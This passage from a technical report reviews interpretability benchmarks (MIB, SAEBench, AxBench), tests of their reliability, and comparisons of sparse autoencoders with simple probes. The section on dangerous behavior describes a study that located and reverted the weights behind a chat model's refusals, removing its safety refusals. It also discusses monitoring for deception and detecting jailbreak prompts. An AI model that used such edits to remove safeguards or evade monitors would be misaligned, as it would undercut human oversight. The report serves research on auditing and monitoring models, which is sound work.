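Two comparisons raise doubts about how much of the CMD ranking reflects finding the true circuit. First, the table shows that information flow routes did as well as EAP-IG-inputs on the known circuit, although its CMD on the language models was many times worse. Second, the replacement values a method uses during its search affected the two tests differently. On GPT-2, plain edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 with values from counterfactual prompts but 0.29 with average values. Mueller and colleagues had expected a gap, partly because the CMD test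 itself uses counterfactual values. On the known circuit, average values did slightly better, scoring 0.78 to 0.73. A single small network is weak evidence, but it is the only one in MIB where researchers can check a circuit against the correct answer.

### How a method proves it has found a variable

In the variable track, the researchers write down a procedure that the model might follow. For addition, they suppose that the model works out whether the ones digits produce a carry, then adds the carry to the tens. A method has to identify where the model stores the carry, and the researchers test this by swapping the carry between two sums.

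In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so there is a carry and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, there is no carry. Following the written procedure for 17 + 25 but using the carry from 30 + 47 would give 32. The researchers run the language model on 17 + 25 and overwrite the proposed location with its contents from 30 + 47. If the model outputs 32, the method passes on this pair. The method's score is the share of pairs on which the model's output matches the procedure's answer.

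The swap can also distinguish two variables that normally vary together. For multiple choice, the proposed procedure finds the position of the correct option and then its letter. Suppose the correct answer to one question is D, and the correct answer to another, whose options are lettered E, Z, F and L, is F, the third option. Copying the position from the second question into the first should make the model answer C, the first question's third letter, while copying the letter should make it answer F.

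### Distributed alignment search

A variable may lie along a direction in the activations that matches no single neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions from labeled pairs of inputs. It starts with random directions at right angles to one another and swaps one input's activation values along them for the other's. Training then adjusts the directions to make the model more likely to give the labeled answer, which is the one the written procedure gives after the same swap.

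With one direction u of length 1, the swap is

h_new = h + (u·h′ − u·h) u

Here h is the activation on the original prompt, h′ is the activation on the counterfactual, and u·h is the amount of h that lies along u. Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8), h = (1, 2) and h′ = (3, −1). The amounts along u are 2.2 for h and 1.0 for h′, so the swap subtracts 1.2 times u from h and gives (0.28, 1.04). This activation has the counterfactual's value along u and is unchanged at right angles to u. If u holds the carry and nothing else, the model should now use the counterfactual's carry with the original prompt's digits. Mueller and colleagues used 16 directions for the carry.

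MIB compares DAS with methods that use fixed units, either SAE latents or neurons (here, the individual numbers in an activation). These methods learn only which units to swap, using the same kind of labels as DAS. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary neurons

The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the expected answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

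| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of correct option, Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Position in easy ARC questions, Llama | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Carry, Llama | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Carry, Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

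DAS had the best average on almost every variable. Mueller and colleagues were not surprised, because only DAS learned its directions from the labels. They treat its score as a reference point for methods that do not learn directions this way.

The result for SAEs is more damaging. Mueller and colleagues tested them on 16 pairings of a model with a variable, and neurons had the higher average score in all 16. In the best layer, SAEs won three times, by one point each. On the project's web page, the *MIB* team adds that SAE results varied widely, sometimes approaching the best method and sometimes the worst. The SAEs came from two large public collections, so the result applies to those SAEs and not to every possible design. The researchers added the reconstruction error back after each swap, so poor reconstruction did not directly disrupt the model. But the swap could not change any part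 of a variable that the SAE had failed to capture, because that part stayed in the error.

A low score doesn't always mean that a method failed. On the carry variable, every method scored at chance in Gemma-2 and had little success in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable, or may store it in a form that linear directions cannot capture. High scores can also mislead. Swapping the whole activation at the last token of the last layer always transfers the answer letter, because the model is about to output it, so the average over layers is more informative for that variable.

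### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting neural networks that process language, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams submitted ten methods, eight for finding circuits and two for finding variables.

The strongest circuit entry on CPR combined existing methods. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, averaged the connection scores from three kinds of attribution patching and a mask-learning method initialized from attribution scores. On the three combinations they entered, this raised the average CPR on the private test set from 1.59 for EAP-IG-inputs to 1.83. The average CMD stayed at 0.03, so the circuits performed the tasks more strongly but were no closer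 to the model.

Another team, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), improved the step from scores to circuits in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*. They noticed that some connections seem to help on one sample of prompts and hurt on another, so they recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training data and discarded connections whose effect kept changing sign. Their CMD scores were among the best for most combinations, but they did worse on multiple choice in Llama, with 0.45 compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, since the best method depended on the metric.

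The only team in the variable track added nonlinear functions to DAS. On Llama, success rose from 75% to 84% for a city's continent, from 58% to 70% for its country and from 63% to 72% for its language, but it did not rise for the carry in addition problems. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough transformation can find variables that the model doesn't contain. For example, it might itself compute the carry from digits in the activation. The team's simpler design did about as well as its more flexible one, so most of the gain did not depend on the extra flexibility, but Arad and colleagues still want further checks.

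### The leaderboard in 2026

By September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) had taken first place on the circuit leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues train MAttr by choosing a random circuit size at each step, mostly patching everything outside the current top-ranked components, and adjusting the ranking so that the model prefers the correct answer by a wider margin. Because the size varies, one training run produces a ranking that works for small and large circuits.

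A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so MAttr's score of 5.6 means that its circuits far overshoot the model. MAttr trains on the same logit difference that CPR adds up, and neither discourages overshooting. Arora and colleagues list this as a flaw of CPR. They also report their own score, which counts how often a circuit prefers the correct answer and gives small circuits more weight. MAttr did well on that too.

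MAttr, the top method on the CPR leaderboard, does poorly on CMD. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared its released circuits, here made of whole components rather than connections, with those from their own method, JuntaLearner. Their totals over the 12 combinations work out to an average CMD of about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. Random circuits in the original MIB results had about 0.7. MAttr did recover the tasks with smaller circuits than JuntaLearner, so overshoot does not explain all of its CPR lead. But the CPR leaderboard alone does not show how differently MAttr's circuits behave from the model they are supposed to explain.

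### Relevance to dangerous behavior

Mueller and colleagues note that many approaches to AI safety rely on localization. For example, a developer might want to find and disable the components responsible for a model's known dangerous ability. Arora and colleagues used MAttr to make a harmful edit of this kind. They found which weights of a Llama chat model made it refuse requests, and restoring 1% of the weights to their values before chat training removed the refusals while preserving the model's other capabilities. This shows that a method that scores near the top of MIB can be used to control a safety-relevant behavior, but one case can't show that higher MIB scores lead to better control.

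Researchers also can't tell from MIB's faithfulness scores whether patching a circuit would disable the behavior, because backup heads may take over. In GPT-2, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the main group of heads for IOI had an effect of 0.14, while patching their backups had an effect of 0.74. When they stopped later components from compensating, the effects were 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

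Researchers added two measures. "Kill" is the share of task performance lost when they patch the circuit, and "net" is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. If patching a circuit removes 70% of the target ability and 30% of each other ability, net is 0.4. On Qwen3-1.7B, a version of EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three because its circuits for all five tasks shared many of the same heads. Using such a circuit to remove a dangerous ability would also damage other abilities.

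All of MIB's tasks are harmless, and most have one-token answers. Short answers make scoring easy, because the model's preference for one token over another is enough to measure the behavior. Dangerous behavior rarely has such a simple measure. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) applies MIB's kind of circuit search to anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it. This first required choosing a measure of anchoring and checking that it tracked the model's behavior. That step would be harder for deception, and with a poor measure, even a perfect search would find the wrong circuit.

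Most importantly, MIB gives every method information that an auditor may not have: the task, the paired prompts and, in the variable track, the variable itself. An auditor looking for an unknown loyalty in a model doesn't know which prompts trigger it, so they have no pairs to patch and no labels for training DAS. An SAE learns its latents without labels and could in principle reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. MIB doesn't score this ability, so its results are good evidence against using SAEs to locate a known variable but little evidence about their value for finding an unknown one.

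## Tests of whether the benchmarks are reliable

A benchmark score can mislead researchers because it is noisy or because it measures the wrong thing. A noisy score changes when researchers repeat the measurement on the same sparse autoencoder (SAE). A score that measures the wrong thing may stay the same every time and still rank a worse SAE above a better one.

Collecting more data reduces random error but not bias. Suppose SAE A is better than SAE B by 0.05, but the metric has a bias of 0.08 in B's favor, so B scores 0.03 higher on average. If the gap between them has a random error of 0.10 in a single run, A still scores higher about four times in ten. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so averaging 100 runs reduces it to 0.01. B then scores higher almost every time, which makes researchers more confident in the wrong conclusion.

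In May 2026, Chanin tested six SAEBench evaluations for both faults. The six were sparse probing, a newer version called sae-probes, automated interpretability, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Chanin left out absorption, which measures one specific fault in an SAE rather than its overall quality, and unlearning, which needs a chat model.

### Scoring the same SAE five times

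Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one public SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Each run used a different random seed, which determines choices such as which 1,000 latents the automated interpretability test describes. The SAE stayed the same, so any spread in its scores was noise.

The spread determines the minimum reliable difference. If two SAEs are equally good and a researcher scores each of them once, the gap between their scores will exceed this value only 5% of the time. When each score has a standard deviation of s, the gap between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. If s were known exactly, the multiplier for 95% confidence would be 1.96. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, which raises the multiplier to 2.78:

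minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

For sparse probing with one latent, s was 0.009, so the minimum reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.009 ≈ 0.035. If one SAE scores 0.72 and another 0.74, a single run of each can't show that the second is better.

| Evaluation | Average score | Standard deviation | As a share of the score | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
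| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

TPP's minimum reliable difference is almost as large as its average score, so one SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as another for a single run of each to distinguish them reliably. With 10 latents removed, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, the standard deviation was 39% of the score. The pattern was similar for a smaller Gemma SAE and for SAEs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, although RAVEL runs only on Gemma.

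RAVEL's combined score is stable because it averages two components, cause and isolation. Each had a standard deviation of about 0.02, but their average had one of only 0.001, which can happen only if one component rises by almost exactly as much as the other falls. Researchers can safely compare the combined score, but a single run isn't a reliable measure of how often an edit succeeds.

### Scoring SAEs as they train

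Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training to see whether scores rose. Two were BatchTopK SAEs and two were Matryoshka SAEs, with an average of 50 or 100 active latents.

As training continued, scores on sae-probes, sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL rose, but SCR and TPP scores fell for all four SAEs when the evaluation removed 50 or more latents. Even with 10 latents removed, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. A team that relied on SCR would conclude that it should have stopped training earlier.

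That conclusion could be correct. Training rewards absorption, so an SAE could get worse at separating concepts even as its reconstruction improves. The decline is therefore a warning sign about the metric, but it does not prove the metric is bad. Tests on SAEs of known quality provide stronger evidence.

Noise alone doesn't explain SCR's problems. When the evaluation removed 20 or fewer latents, the four SAEs' SCR scores differed 3.5 to 3.9 times as much as a typical SAE's score fluctuated between checkpoints. For automated interpretability, the ratio was only 1.8. SCR scores clearly reflected some difference between the SAEs, but it may not have been a difference in quality.

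These four SAEs were very different, but researchers more often compare small changes to one design. Chanin therefore also trained four variants of Matryoshka, with three seeds each, that differed only in how many nested portions of the dictionary each training step used. Chanin calculated how much of the variation in each of 34 measures came from the choice of variant rather than the training seed or the checkpoint. In simulations of pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

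Only seven of the 34 measures passed that mark. Three measure reconstruction, and a fourth measures the share of latents that are ever active. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score. For sparse probing with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%. If a team trains each variant once and picks the one that scores best on this metric, its choice will mostly reflect the seed.

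There was also almost no agreement, on average, between the metrics' rankings of the Matryoshka variants. Chanin measured agreement with rank correlation, which is 1 if two metrics put the SAEs in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants, compared with 0.44 for the four very different SAEs.

The result shows that researchers can't use the other 27 measures to choose between variants as similar as the Matryoshka ones. It doesn't prove that the measures are faulty, because nobody knows whether these variants differ in quality. If they don't, even a perfect metric would not separate them.

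### Scoring SAEs of known quality

For the third test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity, on SynthSAEBench's artificial activations, whose true features are known. Chanin then measured how closely each SAE's directions matched those of the true features, to see whether SAEBench's metrics would rank the SAEs in the same order.

This required artificial versions of the tasks. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether either of two features is active, much as the concept "letter L" may combine features for the capital and lowercase letter. Chanin left out automated interpretability and RAVEL, which need real language.

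The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the match with the true directions. The number of latents used or removed is in parentheses.

| Evaluation | Low setting | Middle setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, combined features | +0.48 (1) | +0.68 (4) | +0.87 (16) |
| TPP | −0.03 (10) | +0.46 (100) | +0.60 (500) |
| SCR | +0.65 (10) | −0.15 (100) | −0.64 (500) |

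Sparse probing tracked SAE quality best. It can identify a bad SAE but has trouble separating good ones, because their scores are all close to the maximum. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

No TPP setting in the table passes both this test and the training test. With 10 latents removed, the score rises during training but is unrelated to quality. With 100 or 500 removed, the score is related to quality but falls during training.

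Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions and gave it the correct activations. With 10 latents removed, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although SCR otherwise looks acceptable at that setting. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to score worse, possibly because a good SAE needs only a few latents for the unwanted concept, so removing hundreds also deletes concepts the classifier needs.

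The result for SCR also depended on the artificial data. With 10 latents removed, its correlation with quality was +0.90 when Chanin made the features' strengths more variable, and −0.10 when the features occurred 1.5 times as often. Each of these checks used only five trained SAEs, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, averaging over more datasets can't fix a metric whose correlation with quality may be positive on some kinds of data and negative on others. Chanin advised researchers to stop using both SCR and TPP.

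### What passed the audit

The most reliable metric was sae-probes. It uses 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled to compare SAEs with ordinary probes, whereas the original sparse probing test uses five. It also tunes each probe's settings on held-out examples. With one latent, its minimum reliable difference was 0.004, about a ninth of the original's. The ground-truth test used artificial tasks, so it supports sparse probing as a procedure but doesn't validate these datasets.

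All the probing tests ignore the directions of an SAE's latents, and more datasets would not fix this. Chanin shuffled the directions of a working SAE, so that each latent was active at the right times but contributed the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, and the sparse probing and automated interpretability scores hardly changed, because these tests measure only when a latent is active. The score on RAVEL, which edits the model through the SAE's directions, fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and the SCR and TPP scores fell to about zero. Steering also depends on the directions, so an SAE could do well on the most reliable metric and be useless for steering.

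The audit also weakens the case for Matryoshka. Of the five SAEBench metrics on which Matryoshka had led, only sparse probing and RAVEL passed the audit, and they are usable only if the differences are large enough. Chanin did not examine absorption.

Chanin acknowledged that the training test covered a single language model, that three training seeds are the minimum for separating the sources of variation, and that the ground truth came from one kind of artificial data. Quality in these tests means agreement with true features, so a metric could pass all three and still not predict whether an SAE helps anyone find a dangerous behavior.

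### SAEs with random parts

A metric can also fail by giving high scores to SAEs that have learned little. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by fixing part of an SAE at random values and training the rest. In one baseline, the latents' directions stayed random. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random, so training could adjust only the threshold at which each latent became active, not the pattern it responded to. In a third, the directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

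The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that their baselines match trained SAEs, and that current metrics therefore can't be used to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

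Saying that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. The comparison uses the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline kept up on all of them. In Korznikov and colleagues' own statistical tests across three model layers, trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL.

When only the directions are random, the encoder still trains normally. Sparse probing uses only the encoder's output, so the score of 0.69 is not evidence that an SAE can do well on probing without learning. The random encoder is a fairer test. It scored 0.64, close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from a single raw activation value without an SAE. A fully trained SAE scored higher than the random encoder, but only by 0.08.

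The directions kept near their random starting points could also change considerably. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of any of them having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given concept is practically zero. But a direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A similarity of 0.6 would reflect substantial learning, since two unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the directions were completely random, the RAVEL score fell to 0.55.

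On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs and baselines had similar RAVEL scores. The trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 in these tests, and an edit that does nothing scores 0.5, so the tests could show almost no difference between the two.

The study shows that only a small part of each metric's scale reflects learning. If replacing the encoder with random numbers lowers the sparse probing score by 0.08, a new design that gains 0.02 has not clearly learned better features. Korznikov and colleagues described their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a judgment of SAEs. They recommended that anyone proposing a new design also train the three baselines and report the difference in scores on each metric.

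### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

Another way to remove learning is to randomize the language model, as Karvonen and colleagues did with Pythia-1B. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. They then had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and predict where they were active.

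For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap between them was wider for the smallest models. Scores were near chance only in a control where Heap and colleagues replaced each token's starting activation with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

A random network can produce describable latents because it still receives real text. The word "average" enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, and random layers keep it distinct from other words, so an SAE can learn a latent for it.

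Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer.

One commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the study, summarized replies from Adam Karvonen, Samuel Marks and other interpretability researchers. The researchers reportedly accepted the results but attributed them partly to the pipeline that generates and scores the descriptions. This is a better defense of SAEs than of the metric, because the pipeline produces the score.

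The study undermines the inference that an SAE with a high average interpretability score has found something the model learned. It doesn't show that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random ones, and Heap and colleagues explicitly declined to claim this. The board-game experiments are evidence against it, since SAEs on a trained chess network captured far more facts about the board than SAEs on an untrained one. The study also doesn't show that the score is useless for comparing two SAEs on the same trained model, where both have access to the same learned concepts.

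### Disagreement between training runs

If an SAE recovers a model's true features, training it again should recover them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in identical order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched latents one-to-one across each pair to maximize total similarity, once using encoder weights and once using the latents' directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

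The two SAEs shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M and 30% of their 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents found in just one of them. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. The older ReLU design was more consistent than TopK.

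Some latents that appeared in only one run were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. A single SAE can therefore miss a concept that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose concluded that researchers should treat an SAE's latents as one useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

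Later work suggests that the runs agree more than these percentages imply. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, created artificial data with 80 features that were free to point in any direction and 20 that all lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because an SAE can describe the same plane with many different sets of directions. In language models too, unstable latents fell within small regions that recurred between runs. The same work also found that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, according to a summary in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026).

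This reply helps someone who wants a general picture of a model's activations, but it is less reassuring for an auditor, because a latent for a rarely triggered behavior might also contribute little to average reconstruction.

A small dictionary can avoid most of the disagreement between training runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes five training runs of a 15-latent SAE on a reasoning model. On average, 93.3% of the latents matched between runs. Fifteen latents are enough to sort a model's reasoning steps into broad types, but not to find a specific concept that nobody expected.

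Several SAEBench scores can level off while an SAE's latents are still changing. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. Loss recovered, sparse probing and TPP were often close to their final values with a tenth of the data or less. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, however, only 2% of the latents from the 5-million-token run closely matched a latent in the 500-million-token run, rising to 29% at 50 million. Two full-length runs might not match perfectly either, so 100% is not the right target.

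In this case, more training data brought the latents closer to those of the longest run. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that enough data would make the two sets of latents converge, but only under the strong conditions that training finds the best solution and that there is just one best set of latents. If several sets fit the activations equally well, as with the features in a plane, no amount of data will determine which one an SAE learns.

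The practical risk depends on how a researcher uses the SAE. For a classifier that uses many latents, it may not matter which ones a particular training run produced. A developer who wants to use a single latent to flag deception has more reason to worry. That developer should retrain the SAE to see whether the latent reappears, because none of SAEBench's eight metrics measures this.

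## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

Ranking sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against one another shows which one is best but not whether any of them is worth using. If three SAEs detect requests for help with a crime with 80%, 84% and 88% accuracy, but an ordinary probe reaches 95%, a developer should use the probe. The probe also takes less compute to train, because it needs only labeled examples, while an SAE first has to learn its latents from the activations for hundreds of millions of tokens.

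A test of usefulness therefore needs an outside baseline. Open Philanthropy required one from applicants who wanted to apply white-box techniques, and MIB's baselines showed that SAEs were worse than ordinary neurons at locating known variables. In early 2025, three studies compared SAEs with simpler methods on tasks closer to practical use: classifying text, steering a chatbot's answers and detecting harmful requests. In each study, at least one simpler method outperformed the SAEs.

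### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Their baselines were five standard ways to build a classifier from raw activations, including logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and a small neural network. The SAE probes used logistic regression on only 16 or 128 latents, chosen much as in SAEBench's sparse probing test.

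They had good reason to expect SAEs to help. A raw activation contains thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on a few examples can easily fit accidental patterns. A probe whose inputs are only a few meaningful concepts should do so less often.

Trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test result would favor SAEs, because one probe might do well by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imitated a researcher who picks whichever method does best on validation data and uses it on new data. They asked whether this researcher would do better with SAE probes among the options. For example, logistic regression might score 0.91 on the validation data and 0.90 on new data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. The researcher would pick the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on new data than with logistic regression.

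With plenty of balanced data, a researcher would pick an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and would get slightly worse results on average than without SAEs. The conclusion was the same under harder conditions.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
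| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test texts, such as translations | Often worse than logistic regression |

The shifted data included a French translation of a task to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent scored 0.99 in English (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) but 0.64 in French, because it was inactive on the French phrase. A developer who used such a latent for monitoring could miss the same behavior in another language.

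The choice of baseline also affected the result. Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the SAE probes beat the baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. But the baselines still used only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline that learns which tokens to use, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as part of a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

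Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether better SAEs make better probes. They compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, using SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Because those designs had clearly improved at reconstruction, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for performance on practical tasks. This is direct evidence, though only for probing, that gains on a standard proxy need not make a method more useful.

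Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that probing is a proxy for usefulness and that even a dictionary of the model's true features might improve a probe only slightly. Doing worse than simpler methods at probing therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has failed to find the true features.

### Detecting and steering concepts in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model to include it in an answer. The tests used the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. Methods that learn from examples had 144 training texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. Open Philanthropy helped fund the work.

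For steering, the researchers gave the model an ordinary instruction and pushed it toward a concept that usually had nothing to do with the request. A language model then graded the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three qualities: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. An answer with grades of 2, 1 and 2 scores

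3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5

If any grade is 0, the overall score is 0, so a model that just repeats "bridge, bridge, bridge" gets no credit for including the concept. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one using five instructions, and reported its score on five others.

The table gives average scores over the four layers. For detection, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For steering, the maximum is 2.

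| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. Difference-in-means takes the average activation on texts with a concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

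Much of the SAEs' failure at detection came from poor descriptions of the latents. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and used the training texts to find the best latent for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. However, this method requires the same labels as a probe, and the probe still did better. It also didn't help steering.

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, where even SAEs beat it. A direction that detects a concept therefore does not always work well for steering a model toward it.

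The detection scores call for some caution. Counting words, without looking inside the model, worked almost as well as the best-chosen SAE latent, so the texts must have contained easy clues. One likely source is how Wu and colleagues chose the instructions. For a concept related to programming, all the positive examples answered programming instructions, but only about 15% of the ordinary negative ones did. A classifier could do fairly well just by recognizing code. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), a follow-up that uses AxBench, reports correcting confounds in this sampling procedure when building its own training data. These clues may have inflated the detection scores of methods that learn from examples, but they can't explain why prompting was so much better at steering.

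Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train chat models to follow instructions. It did even better on the larger model, with scores above 1.07. These results are enough to justify prompting for tasks like getting a chatbot to mention a bridge, but they are less decisive for safety. A developer may want to control a model that ignores its instructions or that a user has tricked into breaking them, and AxBench doesn't test this case.

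### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting a deceptive model, SAEs should already make some easier task possible or at least come close to the best existing method. They chose the task of detecting harmful user requests.

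The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safety training, and the jailbreaks in the test set differed from those in the training set. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for synonyms for its key words. A detector that looked only for dangerous words would wrongly flag these.

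A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.999 on the new prompts. Single SAE latents couldn't fit even the training data. An SAE probe with about 20 latents did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Some of the loss occurred because the SAE discarded information that a linear probe needed for unfamiliar prompts. When the team trained the probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, it scored 0.048 lower on new kinds of prompts but only 0.002 lower on familiar ones, so a test on familiar prompts would barely have revealed the problem.

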